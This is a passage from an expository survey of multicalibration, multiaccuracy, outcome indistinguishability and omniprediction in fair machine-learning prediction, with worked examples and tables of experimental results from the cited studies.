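Even perfect data may reflect injustice. If people earn less because of past discrimination, a lender that predicts repayment accurately will count their low incomes against them. Some researchers therefore favour equalizing error rates as a corrective. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment is sometimes right, but argue that it would be wrong for a company that predicts genetic disease. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population,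 and lowering their predicted risk to equalize error rates would not help them. The company should instead predict accurately within both populations, even if more Ashkenazi customers receive false alarms. This example shows that correction is sometimes harmful, but it doesn't settle the case of loans, where the difference between groups may itself result from discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that a lender could multicalibrate first and then apply a corrective adjustment.

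### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned the correction step into a tool for customers who can query a model but not retrain it. The customer needs a fairly small set of labelled examples. A simple learning algorithm, the auditor, looks for a function $h$ that is large where the model $f$ errs. If

$$\mathbf{E}\left[h(x)\,(f(x) - y)\right] > \alpha,$$

the method lowers predictions where $h$ is positive, raises them where it is negative and audits again. It searches separately among the people the original model accepted and those it rejected, since the model may go wrong for different reasons in each.

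The three experiments, all from 2018, used a face classifier trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, a neural network that predicted a simulated disease, and another that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. The auditors received no information about race or skin colour in the face tests, about age or sex in the disease test, or about race or sex in the income test. The table gives error rates in percent.

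| Test | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender detection, first face set | Everyone | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| | Women | 23.1 | 11.3 |
| | Men | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| | Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 |
| Gender detection, balanced face set | Everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| | Dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 |
| | Light-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Simulated diagnosis | Everyone | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| | Older women | 36.8 | 26.5 |
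| | Older men | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Income | Everyone | 19.3 | 14.7 |
| | Black women | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| | White men | 24.9 | 18.3 |

The worst-served groups gained the most. The audit needed only 855 labelled images for the balanced face set. The auditor's output helped explain the errors. In the first round on that set, the images it marked as most affected were all of women, and the least affected were of men in suits. In the second round, the most affected were all of dark-skinned women.

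Some groups did worse, however, and men's error rate on the first face set more than quadrupled. The paper's "do-no-harm" theorem permits this because it allows a group's error to reach three times its original level plus a small allowance. Customers who can retrain the model may also get better results by doing so, since retraining its last two layers cut the error for dark-skinned women to 6.8 percent. The diagnosis result is only a demonstration, since the researchers designed the disease to follow different rules in different groups.

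Kim, Ghorbani and Zou make no assumptions about the original model, which may even come from someone who set out to discriminate. Their guarantee is consistent with the backdoor theorems because it covers groups that make up a noticeable share of the population, while a backdoor affects almost no ordinary inputs.

### Similar treatment and personal preference

Multicalibration compares predictions with outcomes, while metric multifairness, proposed by Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, compares how a classifier treats different people. It requires that, for each set of pairs of people in the collection $\mathcal{C}$, the average difference in treatment exceed the average distance under a similarity metric by at most $\tau$.

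Suppose a lender measures similarity by adjusted credit scores, and population $P$ has better credit on average than population $Q$. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the comparison between the two whole populations, the large average distance between them allows the lender to treat everyone in $P$ better than everyone in $Q$. Unqualified members of $P$ could then be treated better than qualified members of $Q$. If $\mathcal{C}$ also contains the set of pairs that match qualified members of $P$ with qualified members of $Q$, the lender must treat these two groups similarly on average, because the average distance between them is small.

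The number of expert judgments needed is roughly $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\gamma\tau^2)$, where $\gamma$ is now the smallest share of sampled pairs that any set contains. For 63 million sets, with $\gamma$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, this is about 18,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. That is feasible for a regulator, though a lot of work for a panel of experts.

Treating similar people alike can be a mistake if they want different things. Suppose two equally qualified job seekers use the same website, but one wants to be a teacher and the other wants to be a nurse. Individual fairness would require the site to show them similar advertisements. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) introduced a definition of fairness that lets the site show each of them the jobs she prefers.

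It is also less strict than envy-freeness, an older condition that nobody should prefer another person's outcome to their own. If everyone wanted to see an advertisement for a surgeon's job, an envy-free site that showed it to one person would have to show it to everyone, whatever their qualifications. The new condition still relies on a similarity measure for each task. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) contrasts this with its own preference-based condition, which applies across categories of advertisement however similarity is measured in each.

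### Multicalibration in industry

Companies were slow to adopt multicalibration. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) blame methods that required engineers to list the groups by hand, ran slowly with many groups and sometimes made models less accurate. Their method, which Meta uses on hundreds of models, needs only a list of attributes. It trains an ensemble of decision trees to correct the model's errors and gives the trees the model's current score as an extra input. A branch can then isolate, say, young renters with scores near 0.6, which is the kind of category the 2018 algorithm corrects. The method repeats this with the new scores and stops when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves.

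On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56 percent, measured over a large collection of automatically generated groups, while the 2018 algorithm reduced it by 1.4 percent. On the short lists of groups that the 2018 algorithm had received in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54 percent and the 2018 algorithm by 36 percent.

In live tests on 27 Meta models, the MCGrad version did significantly better on 24 than a version with Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores along a single curve. On another platform, MCGrad improved log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, for 88.7 percent of 120 models. The median improvement was a modest 1.4 percent, and some models got worse. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of these and attributed the declines mostly to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. The company was evaluating its own product,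 but the live tests are good evidence that multicalibration can make models more accurate. The production results do not include errors by subgroup, so they don't show whether any group of people received fairer predictions.

It is less clear when a model needs multicalibration. According to Tax and colleagues, Hansen and co-authors found in 2024 that isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that ignores groups, often did about as well as algorithms designed for multicalibration. The MCGrad benchmarks partly support this. On the large collection of groups, isotonic regression reduced error by 9.6 percent, much more than the 2018 algorithm but much less than MCGrad. All the methods in that comparison started from logistic regression, a simple model that leaves a lot of error to correct.

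### Measuring someone else's predictor

One difficulty for an outside auditor measuring multicalibration error is noise. In a group of 25 people who each have a 50 percent chance of some outcome, the observed rate will typically differ from the predicted rate by about 10 percentage points even if the predictions are perfect. An auditor who reports the worst error over thousands of small groups will therefore mostly report chance variation. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) divide each group's error by the amount expected from chance alone, so that small groups count only when their errors are unusually large.

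The second difficulty is computational. Okoroafor proves that for some classes, even approximating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard, although learning a multicalibrated predictor for the same classes is feasible. The auditor has to find the single group with the largest total error across all scores, ignoring signs. The predictor may be too high for that group at some scores and too low at others, so with $m$ scores there are $2^m$ patterns to try. An auditor can avoid this by measuring a stricter quantity, swap error, which allows a different group for each score and takes only $2m$ searches. A small swap error guarantees that the ordinary error is also small, but the predictor may still be multicalibrated when the swap error is large.

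### Predictions made one at a time

In the online version of the problem, a forecaster makes predictions over $T$ rounds and can't assume that the future will resemble the past, because an adversary may choose the outcomes. Existing algorithms keep the total multicalibration error to about $T^{2/3}$. Researchers recently found a method for ordinary calibration that does very slightly better, which raised the question of whether multicalibration could improve as well.

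*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a forecaster can't guarantee multicalibration error below about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, even with three groups that don't overlap. In the proof, the forecaster knows the true probability in every round. One group contains the rounds where the forecast is well above this probability, another those where it is well below, and the third those where it is about right. Forecasts that are too high or too low build up error in the first two groups, while forecasts near the true probability build up error from chance in the third. If the true probability cycles through about $T^{1/3}$ values, each comes up about $T^{2/3}$ times, and the total of its outcomes differs from the expected total by about $T^{1/3}$. Adding these differences over all the values gives an error of about $T^{2/3}$.

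These groups depend on the forecasts themselves. If the number of groups is fixed and they depend only on who or what the prediction is about, the forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each pattern of overlap, which makes multicalibration essentially no harder than calibration. The $T^{2/3}$ limit applies again, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of such groups grows like $\log^3 T$. At the $T^{2/3}$ rate, the average error per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

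## Outcome indistinguishability and predictions that serve many uses

A doctor tells a patient that she has a 70 percent chance of surviving five years. We will see only one outcome for her, and either one is consistent with the forecast. Under multicalibration, the number means that in every group in the class, about 70 percent of the people with that score survive. In 2021, Dwork and colleagues gave a more general answer. They treat a predictor as a recipe for generating outcomes and ask whether anyone could tell those outcomes from real ones.

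### Four levels of access

Let $y$ be the real outcome for a patient $x$, and let $\tilde y$ be a simulated one, the result of tossing a coin that gives 1 with probability $p(x)$. The predictor $p$ satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a family of distinguishers if every $A$ in the family satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] - \Pr[A(x, \tilde y; p) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The strength of this requirement depends on how much of $p$ the distinguisher can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a survival predictor using patients' files, with outcomes that are either all real or all simulated. In the table, $s$ is the size of the board's tests, $q$ is the number of queries each test makes, and $d$ is the number of bits describing each patient.

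| Access | What the board sees | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patients and outcomes | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample | Also the prediction for each patient in the files | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle | Also predictions for any other patients it asks about | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code | The whole program | $d^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$, for tests of polynomial size |

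When distinguishers have no access to the predictor, outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of all patients, and 70 percent of its members survive although their scores average 0.5. A distinguisher that outputs 1 for every survivor in the group will output 1 on 7 percent of the real files and 5 percent of the simulated ones. Conversely, any distinguisher that ignores the scores is determined by two groups of patients, those for whom it outputs 1 if they survived and those for whom it outputs 1 if they died.

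Sample access corresponds to multicalibration. In the previous section's lending example, some borrowers had a score of 1 but only a 0.8 chance of repaying. A distinguisher that sees the scores can output 1 whenever a borrower with a score of 1 defaults. Such a default never happens in the simulation, but in reality one in five of those borrowers defaults.

At every level, the learner can build a predictor with the correction method from the previous section, using distinguishers instead of groups to find errors. About $1/\varepsilon^2$ corrections are enough, however complicated the real process is. But with oracle access, each corrected predictor must contain a copy of the previous one for every query the distinguisher makes. If each distinguisher makes ten queries and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the size bound is about $10^{100}$, ignoring constants.

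Some growth of this kind is unavoidable under the standard assumption that counting the sets of $k$ mutually connected points in a network takes $d^{\Omega(k)}$ time, where $d$ is now the number of points in the network. Dwork and colleagues construct a case in which the tests take roughly $d^3$ steps, but any predictor that passes them needs about $d^{\alpha k}$ steps for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. Here $k$ can be any fixed number, with $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$. This is unusual because in cryptography an imitation normally needs to be only somewhat more complex than the tests it has to pass.

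Dwork and colleagues conclude that where courts use risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the program, since they can run only weaker tests with past predictions alone. The theorem supports this in principle, but its hard cases are artificial, so we can't infer from it how much queries would reveal about any real risk score. Queries also wouldn't expose a signature backdoor.

### What the score says about one person

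Passing these tests does not show that the patient's true probability is 70 percent. The constant score of 1/2 discussed earlier passes every efficient test even though it is wrong about each person. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can produce an "incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

Two calibrated forecasts can disagree about the same event. Gopalan and Hu note that one may put the chance of rain at 60 percent and another at 30 percent, because they average over different sets of days. Suppose, similarly, that 70 percent of older patients survive, as do 30 percent of patients with irregular tumours and 50 percent of patients in both groups. For an older patient with an irregular tumour, a forecaster who uses only age predicts a 70 percent chance of survival, and one who uses only tumour shape predicts 30 percent. A board that also tested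 predictions for patients in both groups would reject both scores, and another measurement might change the number again. A score of 70 percent is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which tests the predictor has passed.

### One score for many decisions

People who weigh mistakes differently often use the same prediction. Suppose a hospital predicts each patient's risk of readmission. A clinic that phones patients loses 1 on a needless call and 19 on a missed readmission, so it should call anyone whose risk is at least 0.05. A home-nursing service loses 2 on a needless visit and 3 on a missed readmission, so it should visit anyone whose risk is at least 0.4. If a patient's risk is 0.2, the clinic should call but the nursing service should not visit.

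The usual approach is to train a separate model for each set of costs. Parikshit Gopalan and co-authors proposed an alternative, omniprediction, in *Omnipredictors* (2021). For a loss $\ell$, let $k_\ell(v)$ be the action with the lowest expected loss when the probability is $v$. Finding it requires no data. A predictor $p$ is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a benchmark class $\mathcal{H}$ of decision rules if, for every loss in the family,

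$$\mathbf{E}[\ell(y, k_\ell(p(x)))] \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{E}[\ell(y, h(x))] + \varepsilon.$$

The clinic and the nursing service can then apply their own thresholds to the same score, and each does nearly as well as the best benchmark rule for its costs.

The 2021 paper proved that multicalibrated predictors are omnipredictors for all convex losses that change at a bounded rate. This was surprising because the definition of multicalibration doesn't involve losses. The proof did little to explain the connection.

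### Acting as if the simulation were real

Kim and his co-authors supplied a more intuitive argument in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022). If outcomes really were drawn from the predictor's probabilities, $k_\ell(p(x))$ would be the best possible action. Now suppose that replacing simulated outcomes with real ones changes the expected loss of these actions by at most $\varepsilon$, and does the same for every benchmark rule $h$. Then

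$$\mathbf{E}[\ell(y, k_\ell(p(x)))] \le \mathbf{E}[\ell(\tilde y, k_\ell(p(x)))] + \varepsilon \le \mathbf{E}[\ell(\tilde y, h(x))] + \varepsilon \le \mathbf{E}[\ell(y, h(x))] + 2\varepsilon.$$

It remains to make the simulated losses match the real ones. Let $\partial\ell(t) = \ell(1,t) - \ell(0,t)$, the extra loss from action $t$ when the outcome occurs. For any rule that takes action $t(x)$, the real expected loss minus the simulated one is

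$$\mathbf{E}[\partial\ell(t(x))\,(y - p(x))].$$

If the action depends only on the score, calibration makes this difference zero. For a benchmark rule, the difference is small if the predictor is multiaccurate for the functions $\partial\ell(h(x))$. In the clinic's case, $\partial\ell$ is −1 for a call and 19 for no call. The simulation therefore gives the right cost for a calling rule if the scores are right on average both among the patients the rule selects for a call and among the rest.

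So calibration plus multiaccuracy is enough for any bounded loss when the benchmark rules make yes-or-no choices. It is also enough for the losses used in linear and logistic regression, even when the rules output numbers. Other losses may require multiaccuracy for a richer class than $\mathcal{H}$.

Calibrated multiaccuracy takes much less computation than multicalibration. If the weak agnostic learner finds rules with correlation $\sigma$, the best methods that Gopalan, Hu and colleagues compared call it about $1/\sigma^2$ times for calibrated multiaccuracy and $1/(\alpha^2\sigma^4)$ times for multicalibration. When $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1, these come to about 100 and 1,000,000 calls. In preliminary experiments, a version of calibrated multiaccuracy written in fewer than 100 lines of Python always matched or beat the best linear predictor for each loss.

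Multiaccuracy alone does not guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose each record contains 100 random bits and the outcome equals the last one, while the tests depend only on how many bits are 1. Predicting that the outcome equals the first bit passes every such test but is right only half the time. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues use an example of this kind in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026). They also prove that calling a multiaccuracy algorithm about $1/\varepsilon^5$ times, with the labels adjusted between calls, produces a predictor nearly as good as the best rule in the class.

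### Whether good decisions require fair predictions

Multicalibration leads to omniprediction, and Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) showed in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* that a stronger form, called swap omniprediction, requires it. In swap omniprediction, an adversary sees the predictor and picks a separate loss function and benchmark rule for each score. The adversary might use the clinic's loss function and one rule for patients with a score of 0.2, and the nursing service's loss function and another rule for those with 0.6. Doing nearly as well as this adversary is equivalent to satisfying a form of multicalibration in which the tests can also use a different group for each score. The 2018 multicalibration algorithm already achieves this form.

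Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an ordinary omnipredictor need not even be right on average over the whole population. Suppose half of all patients will be readmitted, but no benchmark rule does better than chance at predicting which half. A predictor that gives everyone a score of 1/2 is then an omnipredictor. Moving a score toward the truth cannot worsen the decisions based on it, so the predictor is still an omnipredictor if we raise the score to 1 for the patients who will be readmitted and leave the rest at 1/2. The average score is now 3/4, although only half the patients are readmitted.

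The same paper shows that, under mild conditions on the losses, predictors whose simulated and real losses match, as in Kim's argument, must satisfy a form of both calibration and multiaccuracy. A hospital therefore can't infer that its scores are fair, or even accurate on average, just because every department makes good decisions with them.

### The price in data

The 2022 method for learning omnipredictors needed many examples, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, while minimizing a single known loss takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is ten billion against 100, before other factors. Okoroafor and colleagues almost eliminated this gap in 2025. They replaced calibration with a weaker condition, proper calibration, which is equivalent up to a factor of two to requiring, for every cut-off $\theta$,

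$$\left|\mathbf{E}[\mathrm{sgn}(\theta - p(x))\,(y - p(x))]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Errors at different scores may cancel, as long as the total error on each side of every threshold stays small. This condition is enough because a decision maker with two options only needs to know which side of a threshold a score falls on, and more complicated losses can be built from such thresholds.

In the online setting, the algorithm's regret is its extra loss over $T$ rounds compared with the best rule in the benchmark class $\mathcal{H}$. This regret is at most about $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal{H}|}$ for every loss in a broad family at once, and no algorithm can do much better even for one loss known in advance. Multicalibration has a $T^{2/3}$ barrier, so omniprediction is easier in this setting. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The algorithm can require more computation,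 however, because for convex losses it has to learn a richer class of rules than $\mathcal{H}$.

For ordinary training data, the 2025 method produces a randomized predictor, so two patients with identical records could receive different scores. Fixing the random choices in advance can break calibration. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an example with two equally common kinds of people, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. The predictor gives the first kind a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if each kind is assigned just one of the two scores, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

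They solve this by estimating a range for the true probability of each kind of record and allowing only scores near that range. The range is narrow for common records, so giving them a fixed score does little harm, and wide for rare records, each of which affects few people. The resulting predictor is deterministic and needs essentially as few examples as the best randomized one, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ for multicalibration and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for omniprediction.

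### Estimates for other populations

A predictor may also have to work for people unlike those it was trained on. Suppose a hospital wants to help a second hospital estimate its death rate. The first hospital's patients are 80 percent young and 20 percent old, while the second's are split evenly. If 5 percent of young patients and 30 percent of old patients die at both hospitals, the first hospital's death rate is 10 percent and the second's is 17.5 percent.

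The standard solution is propensity scoring. An analyst estimates $\sigma(x)$, the probability that a person with features $x$ comes from the first population (the source) rather than the second (the target), and weights each source outcome by $w(x) = (1-\sigma(x))/\sigma(x)$. In the example, each young patient's outcome gets a weight of 0.625 and each old patient's gets 2.5. The analyst needs data on the target population's features and must fit new weights for each new target.

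Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, instead train one predictor on the source and average its predictions over the people in the target. With the correct weights, the error of this estimate is the size of

$$\mathbf{E}_{\text{source}}[w(x)\,(y - p(x))],$$

which multiaccuracy keeps below $\alpha$ if the class contains $w$. The predictor is therefore prepared for every target whose weights are in the class, even if nobody had that target in mind during training. If the class contains only an approximation to $w$, the guarantee weakens by the error of that approximation. Kim, Kern and colleagues call the condition multicalibration, but they note that the weaker version, multiaccuracy, is enough for their theorem.

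Both methods assume that outcomes depend on the recorded features in the same way in both populations. If the second hospital treats its older patients better, so that fewer of them die, both estimates will be wrong, and data on its patients' features alone won't reveal the problem.

Kim, Kern and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys linked to death records. They used data on 20,050 adults from one survey (the source) to estimate 15-year mortality among 19,738 people in the other (the target). Mortality was 27.7 percent in the source and 17.6 percent in the target, partly because the source had a larger share of people aged 75 and over (13.7 percent, compared with 6.8 percent). The table gives the size of each method's error in percentage points. The two predictors are random forests, which average many decision trees.

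| Group | Source average | One propensity model | Separate propensity model per group | Ordinary predictor | Multicalibrated predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
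| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

The multicalibrated predictor beat the ordinary one in all of the study's 12 groups except the oldest. It beat the separate propensity models in seven of the 12, although it was trained without data from the target. Its error for people aged 18 to 24 was still large relative to their actual mortality of 2.2 percent. The two surveys also covered the same country at about the same time, so the assumption about outcomes was more plausible here than it would be for hospitals in different countries.

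A second experiment used 31,319 online interviews to estimate turnout in the 2014 midterm elections, and artificially exaggerated the differences between the source and target populations. Multicalibration with ridge regression, a linear method, kept errors low overall. Multicalibration with decision trees did well when the differences were generated by a tree, but made considerable errors when they were generated by a logistic model. Multicalibration can adapt to unforeseen populations only if its class of tests can describe how they differ from the source.

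### Multicalibration in complexity theory

Multiaccuracy is equivalent to a condition that complexity theorists have studied since 2009. Their regularity lemma states that any function, however complicated, has a simple stand-in that a given family of tests cannot distinguish from the original. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) asked what multicalibration, a stronger condition, would add.

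One answer concerns Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. If every simple program gets a function wrong on at least a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, the lemma guarantees a set of inputs on which simple programs do hardly better than guessing. In its best version, the set contains at least a fraction $2\delta$ of the inputs. The multicalibration version divides the inputs into a modest number of pieces and finds a hard set within each sufficiently large piece, without assuming that the function is hard overall. If the function equals 1 on 30 percent of a piece and 0 on the rest, the hard set covers at least 60 percent of that piece. An earlier result of this kind needed a far more complex division of the inputs.

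Multicalibration grew out of ideas from complexity theory, and Kim told Quanta Magazine that it was "cool to see them go back to complexity and sort of run full circle".
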